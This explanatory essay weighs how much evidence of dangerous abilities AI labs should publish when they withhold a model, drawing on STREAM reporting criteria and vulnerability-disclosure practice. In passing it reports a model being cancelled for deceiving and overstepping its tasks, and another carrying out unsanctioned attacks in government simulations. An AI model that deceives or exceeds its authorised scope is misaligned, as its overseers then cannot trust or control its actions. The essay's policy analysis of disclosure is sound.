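# How much evidence of dangerous abilities an AI lab should publish when it decides not to release a model

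## What a lab can publish when it holds a model back

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, normally release a new model to the public soon after they finish training and testing it. Occasionally a lab decides that a model is too dangerous to release this way, usually because of an ability. For example, the model can break into well-defended software or could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The two best-known cases are GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026.

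When a lab withholds a model because it considers the model too dangerous to release, outsiders cannot examine the model and have to rely on what the lab publishes. If the lab publishes very little, they cannot tell whether it is responding to a real danger or promoting its model. But some of the material in a detailed report may help the people the lab was worried about.

### Three ways of holding a model back

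Labs use some models only internally, to write code, do research and train the next model, and the public may not know that these models exist. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that people there are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The law covers internal use only in part. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description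 of how a model is used. Neither specifies what the public should see.

In a limited release, the lab gives chosen organisations access to the model under terms that restrict how they use it. Mythos Preview went to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity work only, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A system card is the document in which a lab reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A limited release gives people who doubt the lab's claims some evidence, because outsiders can use the model, though the lab chooses those outsiders.

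The third option is to delay the release. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 nine months after announcing it, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts. A delay can also be very short. In September 2026, OpenAI promised in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement to give the model to a limited set of organisations that day and to paying users over the following days. Unlike keeping a model for internal use, delay eventually lets doubters test the lab's claim and find out whether it exaggerated.

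These categories overlap. Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that when OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it said it would keep building later versions from the same base model. OpenAI's stated reason was that the model deceived more and overstepped its tasks more than earlier models. That is a concern about behaviour and not an ability as such, but the decision left outsiders in the same position as one based on ability would have.

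### The check that goes missing

Normally, outsiders can check a lab's claims soon after it releases a model. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a table of record scores, and *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, collected the first reactions. Eight minutes after the model went live, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, tested it and found it very unstable and odd. Eight minutes is too short for a thorough evaluation, but anyone who doubted Shumer or OpenAI could try the model themselves.

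The same check applies to claims about safety. In its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI reported a new test in which the model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% for an earlier model running without its production safeguards. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its own simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models, as Jackson describes. The two tests measured different things, so OpenAI's 0% may well have been accurate, but the institute's results made it much less reassuring.

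Withholding a model prevents most of this outside checking. If a lab said that a public model could write working attacks on web browsers, security researchers would test the claim the same day by asking the model for some. When the model is withheld, they can only read what the lab publishes. Outside testing can fill part of the gap. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, for example, reports the AI Security Institute's tests of that model. But one invited tester provides a much narrower check than everyone with an account would.

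### What a reader with bad intentions can learn

The standard vocabulary for the risks of publishing comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The obvious kind is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

Bostrom's category of attention hazard is less obvious and matters more here. Drawing attention to a particularly potent idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, most of them ineffective, and a public warning narrows the search. Bostrom used a separate term, "idea hazard", for the related effect of merely showing that something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, which makes others more likely to try to copy it. A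 lab that announces a dangerous ability creates both hazards, and "attention hazard" can serve as the name for the pair.

Secrecy also creates an attention hazard. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may infer that it is valuable and invest more in finding it. A lab that publicly announces it is withholding a model and then refuses to discuss it still faces this hazard, which it can avoid only by keeping the whole decision secret.

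### Five levels of disclosure

What a lab can publish ranges from a single sentence to a working weapon. It is useful to divide this range into five levels, each of which gives a sceptic, or a person planning harm, something new. Other scales exist, such as the one in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which grades the access labs give outside evaluators as minimal, substantial or comprehensive.

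In a bare claim, the lab says the model is too dangerous and gives a reason but no data. This gives sceptics little beyond a public commitment they can hold the lab to later. For misusers, it creates an attention hazard but provides no operational information. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra was close to this level. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes a statement to journalists about the trade-off between staying within a task's scope and giving up too easily. Scientists who commented for the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision, but Fazl Barez of Oxford said the company had not publicly explained its terms, and Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

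Next, a lab can publish headline scores, such as the percentage of a set of problems the model solved or the number of flaws it found. These usually come from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. A score gives the sceptic a specific claim that could turn out to be wrong, and one they can compare with other models' scores. But it can be hard to know what a score measures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI took a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols and made the questions open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers who knew the original could not interpret the new score without an account of the change. Scores also show the misuser which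 fields the model is strong in and roughly how strong, so the attention hazard is more specific than before.

A sceptic can start to challenge a result when the lab publishes its test method, elicitation and baselines. Elicitation is the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance, and a baseline is how well people do on the same task without the model. Both help readers judge uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with the means they already had. A high score for the model is not very alarming if an expert with a search engine scores nearly as well. McCaslin and colleagues ask labs to report, among other things, the exact model version, the safeguards switched on during the test, the number of runs, how the human comparison group was recruited, and what result would have ruled the danger in or out. Labs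 often report less than this. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, find that labs' documents typically contain scores, summaries or selected examples, but too little for an independent researcher to rerun the evaluation.

Some details of the test method would help a misuser much more than others. The size of the human comparison group is useless to them, but a detailed account of elicitation could help quite a bit, since prompts and tools that get the best performance from a withheld model may also improve a weaker one that anybody can use.

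Test items are the questions put to the model, and transcripts record its answers. An expert who sees them can judge whether the questions are hard and the answers right, and can put the same questions to other models, though not to the withheld one. But in a test of biological weapons knowledge, a correct answer may be the information a misuser wants. McCaslin and colleagues want every report to include at least one example item and response. Where details are sensitive, they want the lab to leave them out, show them to an independent third party, and publish that party's statement, called an attestation.

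The last level is the working artefacts the model made. In software, these are mainly exploits. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability, which is a flaw that weakens a program's security. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name the ability to build exploits as a primary motivation for the limited release of Mythos Preview. A sceptic who runs an exploit and sees it succeed will have little doubt that it works, but will still be quite unsure how much human help the model had. Publishing the exploit also lets people misuse it without needing the model.

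Some artefacts are not dangerous. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Any competent mathematician can check a proof without access to the model that produced it, and a proof can't be used to attack a hospital. Such a proof is strong evidence that the model is very capable, but only indirect evidence that it is dangerous, which is the claim a lab has to support when it withholds a model.

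### Why a reader should not simply trust the lab

Labs have reasons both to overstate and to understate how dangerous a model is. The developer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz" around it, but that the caution was probably warranted for Mythos Preview. A lab with an alarming model also has a stronger case for being consulted when governments write the rules. In the same comments on GPT-6.1 Astra, Barez worried about companies capturing regulation for their own benefit.

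Liability and regulation, by contrast, give labs reasons to publish less. A court or regulator can later use a published finding that a model could help cause mass harm, and such a finding is awkward for a lab whose staff use that model every day. Charnock and colleagues list regulators' attention, and rivals speeding up their own work in response, among the drawbacks of openness about internal models. Other industries have a poor record of disclosing evidence against their own products. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests, the tobacco companies' funding of favorable research, and Merck, which obscured worrying heart data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

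The money a lab loses by withholding a model doesn't settle which motive is stronger. Jackson expected people to accuse OpenAI of scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra to stir up interest, but noted that customers were promising to switch to Anthropic and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Giving up the income from a launch is some evidence of sincerity, but it is weaker than it looks because outsiders can't see how much the lab is giving up. A lab might lose very little by withholding a model that was too expensive to run or not very good.

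### What makes evidence persuasive

A small calculation shows what published evidence has to do. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a reader gives a lab's claim of danger a 20% chance of being true, and the lab then publishes a set of impressive scores. A truthful lab would publish such scores with probability 0.9. An exaggerating lab could pick favourable tests and would manage it with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the claim is true is now

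(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

The reader has barely moved. Now suppose the lab publishes something that an exaggerating lab could produce with probability only 0.05, such as confirmation from the maintainers of a dozen major programs that the model found serious flaws in their code. The truthful lab's figure is still 0.9, and the answer becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 82%.

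The truthful lab behaved the same way in both cases. The ratio of the two probabilities rose from 1.5 to 18 only because an untruthful lab would have found it harder to do the same in the second case. More weak evidence is a poor substitute for strong evidence. Five independent items with a ratio of 1.5 would raise the reader's confidence to about 65%, but five sets of scores from one lab are not independent, since a lab that inflated the first set probably inflated the rest.

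The same arithmetic applies when a lab doesn't publish the strong evidence. If truthful labs publish it 90% of the time, a reader's confidence that the lab is truthful falls from 20% to under 3%. But if the evidence is hazardous and truthful labs publish it only 30% of the time, that confidence falls only to about 16%. How suspicious readers should be therefore depends on how dangerous the evidence would be to publish, which outsiders don't know.

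Evidence is persuasive when it is hard to fake, not when it is merely detailed. A lab that chose its own tests can easily produce two hundred pages of charts, but it may struggle to get one sentence from a body that has examined the model and has a reputation to lose. Detail helps sceptics when someone could use it to show that the lab's claims are false. Any usable detail also helps someone who wants to cause harm, whether or not anyone can check it.

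People who agree on all of this still take four different positions on what a lab should do. Some think it should publish enough about its tests for outsiders to check the claim themselves. Others think it should publish the results at once and the details later, when defenders have had time to act. A third group would withhold the sensitive evidence from the public but show it to independent reviewers, who would then state what they saw and concluded. A fourth group thinks a lab should say little, because others can learn where to look even from the news that a dangerous ability exists.

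## The case for publishing enough that outsiders can check the claim

When a lab announces that a model is too dangerous to release, governments consider new rules, investors revalue the lab and its competitors, and the people who defend computer networks or watch for disease outbreaks move staff to the new threat. If the claim is wrong, they waste that effort and will be slower to believe the next warning. They may also fail to act on a correct claim that comes with little evidence. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments and outside experts need thorough documentation of dangerous capability evaluations to avoid too much or too little caution, and that early results give everyone else time to prepare.

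The lab also has an interest in being believed. Few people would accept a drug company's word that a trial had succeeded without seeing how the company ran it, and those who favour full publication see no reason to treat an AI lab differently. OpenAI itself says that it treats safety as a science, Anthropic says much the same, and labs often present their test results in documents that look like scientific papers. But as McCaslin and colleagues point out, these documents often lack what makes science credible: predictions that could turn out false, careful experimental design, and enough detail for others to examine and repeat the work. Other fields dealt with this problem by writing reporting rules. Clinical researchers have the CONSORT guidelines for trials, and many social scientists now preregister their studies, stating in advance what they will measure and how they will interpret it.

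Publishing the test method helps outsiders check a lab's claim even when they can't run the model. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not allow replication if the model is private. But outsiders can still give the same test to public models, including the lab's own earlier ones, and see whether they get the scores the lab reported for them. They can also recruit their own experts to take the test, and they can give it to a model of similar strength when another lab releases one, perhaps some months later. A lab that had exaggerated would risk exposure each time, so a report that includes the method is better evidence than a score alone.

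### The STREAM criteria

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to give AI rules of this kind. They published it in August 2025 after taking comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so no single test has to meet all 28. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it falls short on any criterion that applies.

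Under *threat relevance*, a lab explains who might misuse the model, how they would do it and which ability they would need. The sample text describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The lab then argues that the test is a proxy for something this group would find hard, states which scores would count as evidence for or against the danger, and includes a sample question.

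The criteria for *test construction and grading* cover the number of questions, their format, who wrote the answer key and how well the graders agreed. Format can change a result a lot. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both its o3 model and the older o1. OpenAI had asked for one correct answer per question. When the test's designers later asked both models to pick out every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden a real improvement.

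The *elicitation* criteria cover the model version, the active safeguards and the testers' methods. For *model performance*, the lab reports average and best scores, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and any results under other conditions, such as without a particular tool. For *baselines*, it describes the people it compared the model with, including how much time they had and what it paid them. If it used no human group, it explains why and offers another comparison. For *interpretation*, it explains how the scores relate to its conclusion, which tests counted most, what results would have changed its mind, whether staff disagreed, how long they had to consider the results, and when it expects a future model to cross an important threshold.

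These rules apply to sets of questions about chemistry and biology. They don't yet cover hacking tests or studies that measure uplift directly, though the authors think extending them to hacking tests would be fairly simple. The lack of rules for uplift studies is a serious gap for a lab that claims its model is dangerous, because these studies come closer to what the lab needs to prove. Uplift studies are also imperfect, because researchers can't recruit terrorists and, for safety, may have to substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one.

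STREAM also grades only the reporting. A report on a badly designed test can get full marks if it describes the test well enough for readers to see its flaws.

### What matters most in a claim of danger

McCaslin and colleagues wrote mainly for labs that are releasing a model and arguing that the risk is acceptable. A lab that withholds a model argues that the risk is unacceptable, so different criteria matter most.

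A lab claiming that a model is dangerous has to name the test score that would establish this. In a sample passage from STREAM, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, because choosing the right option is probably much easier than helping someone at the bench. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the model has those skills. Since an easy test can clear a model but does little to show that it is dangerous, the lab also has to defend its test as hard and realistic enough for the score to support its claim.

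The human baseline also matters more when a lab argues that its model is dangerous than when it argues for safety, because a weak baseline makes the model look stronger and so helps the lab's case. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testers may set the bar too low and overstate the risk if they give people too little time, poor tools or no reason to try. Even well-meaning testers can easily get the comparison wrong. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini beat experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, which is a good deal more alarming. But they note that on one of those tests, the humans had taken a harder version than the model.

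Small differences between a model's score and experts' scores may be due to chance. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range in which its score on similar questions would fall, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scored 87% may be no better. Human comparison groups are often small, so their averages are uncertain too. McCaslin and colleagues expect labs to report the best score as well as the average, because a single dangerous answer could do a lot of harm. This is sensible, but a lab that ran a test fifty times and reported only the best run would be exaggerating, so readers also need to know the number of runs.

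A lab should also say what result would have led it to release the model. If no result would have changed its decision, the tests played no part in it. Ideally, the lab files its decision rule with an outside body before testing begins. In STREAM's sample text, for example, a lab raises its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the experts' average on two or more tests, and another is that it raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

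Details of how testers elicited a model's abilities matter less when a lab claims the model is dangerous than when it claims the model is safe. A lab claiming safety has to show that its testers tried hard, because a low score may only mean that they prompted the model badly. If mediocre prompting produced a high score, the danger is greater than the lab reported. A sceptic would still want to know how many attempts, how much computing and how much expert help the score required, since a novice might not have the same resources, but the lab can give those amounts without publishing its prompts.

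Overlap between the test and the model's training data has the opposite effect. A model that saw the questions in training will score higher than its ability warrants and look more dangerous than it is. None of STREAM's criteria deals with this directly, which seems like an omission when a lab is claiming that its model is dangerous.

### From one line to a result that others can check

Suppose a lab announces that its model "beats experts" at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The invented figures in STREAM's sample passages, treated as results from a single test, show how much that claim could leave out. Fifteen scientists with doctorates average 62% (95% interval about 52% to 72%). The model averages 47% under standard conditions, and its best run reaches 69%. With extra tools, more computing power and five attempts at each question, with only the best counted, it averages 64% (interval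 59% to 69%).

The lab could quote the 69% or the 64% to say that its model beats experts, or use the same data to say that the model falls well short of them. The 64% is not clearly different from the experts' 62%, and getting it required someone to pick the best of five attempts using an answer key, which a person planning an attack does not have.

The table lists what a report that met the STREAM standard would add to the one-line claim. The right-hand column is a judgement, based partly on which details McCaslin and colleagues allow labs to leave out.

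| What the report adds | Why a sceptic wants it | Help to a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse the model, and which obstacle the test represents | To see whether the test bears on a real threat | Little, if general |
| The score that would rule the danger in, and when the lab chose it | To see whether the lab moved the threshold afterwards | None |
| Number of questions, format and scoring rules | To see whether guessing or generous marking explains the score | None |
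| Who wrote the answer key, and how well graders agreed | To see whether the "right" answers are right | None |
| A sample question and answer | To judge how hard the test is | High in full, little after redaction |
| Model version and active safeguards | To know which system the result describes | None |
| Number of attempts, computing budget, hours of expert help | To judge whether an ordinary user could get the same result | Little |
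| Prompts, tools, fine-tuning data, ways around safeguards | To judge or repeat the testers' method | High |
| Average and best scores, with runs and intervals | To see whether luck explains the result | None |
| Scores with and without particular techniques | To see what produced the high score | Some |
| Experts' number, qualifications, time, tools and pay | To see whether the comparison is fair | None |
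| What would have changed the conclusion, and who disagreed | To see whether the tests influenced the decision | None |

Nine of the twelve items give little or no help to someone intent on misuse. Those nine include everything a reader needs to see that the 64% figure doesn't support the headline.

### How much labs disclose

Reed and colleagues graded three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately, then all three authors met to settle differences. They also invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria that applied, eight were fully met in at least one report, another eight were partly met in at least one, and seven were not met in any. The reporting on any single test met a smaller share. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria on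 one test and 8 of 22 on another, Anthropic never more than 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind never more than 5 of 19. Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether these required recalling facts or planning.

The three graders had all helped write STREAM, and the labs had published their reports before it existed. The graders chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time. The rest of the industry was therefore probably doing worse, but the graders had the impression that reporting was improving.

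Later evidence partly supports that impression. *Silent Updates* (2026) compares nine companies and finds that seven publish numerical safety results and six compare those results across versions of a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to more than two hundred pages. But these counts show only whether companies publish numbers, and a long report can still leave out the baseline. Practice also varies widely. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the documents accompanying freely downloadable models often contain only a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" and don't describe any tests.

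A wider audit, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), had worse results. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Two team members scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The drop is hard to interpret because the team had replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. Many of the indicators also cover topics such as training data and energy use, which have little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

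The findings on risk, where companies earned 32% of the available points, are more relevant here. Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM disclosed enough for outsiders to rerun its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The standard IBM met is demanding, because Wan and colleagues required companies to publish code and prompts. A lab that had really found a dangerous biological ability would be right not to meet that standard in full.

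Fear of helping misusers can't explain everything that labs leave out. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected roughly 102,000 published test results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The missing settings were mostly the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is. Neither would be much use to someone planning an attack. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. The collection relies on leaderboards and converted records, so it may miss details that a lab printed deep in a long document, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

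Ghosh and colleagues' findings also show why the settings matter. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Ghosh and colleagues did not allow for chance variation, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, readers who see one lab's score usually have no second measurement to compare it with, and when they do, the two often differ.

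It also matters whether labs say in advance what would make them hold a model back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. These grades measure written commitments, and a lab may behave better or worse than its policy. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its policy used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. If a lab with such a policy withholds a model, outsiders can't easily tell whether it followed an existing rule or made one up at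 the time.

### Whether full methods would help the wrong people

The main objection is that published elicitation methods could improve a weaker model that anybody can use. The gain could be large. McCaslin and colleagues themselves cite a finding that a single technique, such as giving a model tools or having it reason step by step, can raise its scores enough to rival those of much larger models.

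Another problem with publishing the questions is contamination. Developers train new models on text from the internet, so a public test tends to end up in the training data and stops being a useful measure. ISED notes that developers can also use released questions to generate similar ones for training, and concludes that only withholding a large share of a test does much to protect it.

Supporters of publication can accept both points and still ask for most of what STREAM requires. Most of the hazardous material in the table is in the elicitation methods and the unredacted questions, with some in the comparison of techniques. ISED recommends maximum transparency by default, with a similar list of exceptions: datasets with dangerous content, findings from attempts to defeat safeguards, and test sets at risk of contamination. It suggests that evaluators who withhold a dangerous dataset describe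 how they built and checked it, perhaps with made-up examples. Reed and colleagues add that one sample question carries far less risk of contamination than a whole test, and that a lab can black out the name of a pathogen and still show how difficult the question is. OpenAI had already published redacted questions like this in 2024. STREAM accepts an attestation where only a sensitive detail would show that the testing was sound.

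This reply works less well for the comparison of techniques. A sceptic has good reason to ask what produced a high score, but someone planning misuse could learn from the answer which techniques are worth trying. A lab could report that a group of unnamed techniques added 16 points, but readers would then have to trust its description of them. Even full reporting can't stop a lab from inventing its figures. It mainly exposes careless tests and slanted presentation, which are probably much more common than fraud.

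The security objection applies to only some of the seven criteria that no lab met in the audit by Reed and colleagues. A lab could plausibly cite security for withholding sample questions and full details of elicitation, although the authors suspect that commercial value also plays a part. Another unmet criterion was a statement of what evidence would have changed the lab's conclusion. That takes a sentence or two, and it is hard to see how anyone could misuse it.

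## The case for publishing results now and details later

A lab can have a good security reason to hold back its elicitation methods, unredacted test questions and the exploits its model wrote. People who favour delay accept this, but they want the lab to publish its results at once and these details later, when they can do less harm. Computer security researchers have handled software vulnerabilities in roughly this way for more than twenty years.

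### How security researchers came to use deadlines

Information about a vulnerability in popular software can help both the people who maintain the software and the people who attack it. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) describe the two camps that formed over whether to publish such information. The "no disclosure" camp held that publishing a flaw tells attackers how to exploit it. The "full disclosure" camp replied that people can't protect themselves from flaws they haven't heard of, and that publicity pushes companies to fix their products.

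CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports on to software companies, announced an early compromise in a message to the Bugtraq mailing list (CERT/CC, 2000). It would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a fix existed. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Government Technology that waiting 45 days for a company's fix "just plays into the hands of the bad guys", who didn't need that long. Paller also thought CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both camps.

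The 45-day rule is still in force, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains why it doesn't simply keep unfixed flaws secret. Other people often find flaws and publish them, sometimes with working exploits, before the company has had a fair chance to fix them. And when no responsible body will publish, researchers who find a flaw often feel they have to go public to force the company to act.

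Coordinated disclosure grew out of this compromise. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, and both keep the details secret during an embargo with a deadline while the maintainer writes a patch. The maintainer releases the patch, users install it, and the finder then publishes the technical details, sometimes after a further wait. If the maintainer misses the deadline, the finder publishes anyway. Without that threat, the maintainer would have little reason to hurry and could extend the embargo indefinitely.

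| Who publishes | Deadline after the report | Extra wait after a patch | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None set | May publish sooner |
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | None | 7 days |
| Anthropic, for reports before 2027 | 90 days | 45 days | 7 days |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days | 7 days |

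Project Zero is a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in software made by Google and other companies. Until November 2026, it gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains why the team dropped the extra 30 days and plans to shorten the 90-day period. With AI, Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, and attackers are more likely to find the same ones. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding details after the patch gives users a false sense of secrecy.

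Three days later, Anthropic announced its own cuts for similar reasons. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) notes that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that models can help write the fixes. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch is released before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. If Silvanovich is right about how quickly attackers can read a patch, that wait mostly keeps the details from people who have made little effort to work them out.

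Shorter deadlines also have drawbacks. Companies that Google consulted warned that an immediate cut would expose users to unfixed flaws. These companies might also fix the flaws Google reported before more serious ones, and some might stop trying to meet the deadline. Google therefore chose to shorten it in steps.

### Announcing a danger without the details

Since 2025, Project Zero has also published a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw, a practice that Willis (2025) announced as a trial. The notice names the company, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. For example, the Project Zero list shows that the team reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026 and that the deadline is 28 January 2027. The list does not describe the flaw. The main purpose is to alert firms that build other companies' software into their own products,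 so that they can ask for the fix.

Willis expected the notices to draw some attention to unfixed flaws but described them as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That attention probably adds little risk, because everyone already assumes that macOS has flaws. A lab that announces an ability no earlier model had tells people something more surprising, so the same kind of notice is riskier.

On the day a lab announces that it is withholding a model, it would publish the model's test scores, an outline of the tests, a list of what it is holding back, and a date for publishing the rest. Governments and defenders could start preparing straight away. Sceptics would get the remaining evidence later, and because the date is public, anyone could see if the lab missed it.

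A promise to publish the details by a set date is also some evidence for the lab's claims. A lab that had exaggerated would struggle to produce thousands of real vulnerabilities four months later, so it would be foolish to promise them, as long as readers will check and hold a broken promise against it.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers had not yet patched over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found. It therefore describes several in general terms, without naming the software, and acknowledges that this makes some of its claims hard to verify. Anthropic promised to publish the supporting documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. In the meantime it published hashes of the documents, which are short codes computed from their contents, so that readers could later check that nobody had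 altered them.

Until the details arrive, though, sceptics have to take a lot on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained two months after the announcement that Anthropic was withholding details and just saying "trust us". Project Glasswing is the programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Schneier had a point even if Anthropic was following normal security practice, because governments and investors react to an announcement within days or weeks. Evidence that arrives after 135 days is too late to inform their decisions, even if it can show that they were wrong.

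The deadline for releasing details has mattered more than the patches. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities found by its models to 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. No outside firm checked 3,225 of those reports before Anthropic sent them, so some of the unpatched vulnerabilities may not be real. Even so, releasing details only after a patch would have kept most of this evidence secret.

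Anthropic has also missed some of its deadlines. In June, the security firm VulnCheck counted ten undisclosed findings that had passed the 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it still had overdue reports on serious flaws and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension may well have been considerate to volunteers with too many bug reports. By comparison, Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records five exceptions in twelve years, all listed publicly.

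It would be even easier for a lab to miss a deadline for publishing evidence about its own model. Normally the person who finds a flaw wants to publish and the company wants more time, so each has a reason to watch the other. A lab that withholds a model sets its own deadline and may benefit from delay, and nobody else can threaten to publish the details because only the lab has them.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

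If a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser, the company that makes the browser can fix it. But if a lab finds that its model can help an untrained person grow a pathogen, there is no obvious company to notify. The lab can restrict its own model but has no control over other labs' models.

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an earlier proposal, would have model developers tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them, in a process modelled on coordinated disclosure. That makes sense for something like a trick that gets past several companies' safeguards, since each company can block it. It is less useful for a general ability, because telling a rival that a model has become very good at biology may just encourage the rival to catch up.

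A lab cannot remove a dangerous ability the way a maintainer patches a software flaw. A patch corrects one mistake and leaves the rest of the program working, but a model uses largely the same skill to find flaws for an attacker as for a maintainer, so removing that skill would also remove much of what makes the model useful. Without a patch, the lab has no natural date for ending the embargo on details.

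Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from computer security without checking that they applied to AI. OpenAI had called its gradual release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", an older name for much the same practice, and its critics also drew on computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe proposed asking how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. It helps attackers less if they would have learned the same thing anyway or can't use it. It helps defenders more if they didn't already know of the problem, if a good solution exists, and if they can spread that solution easily.

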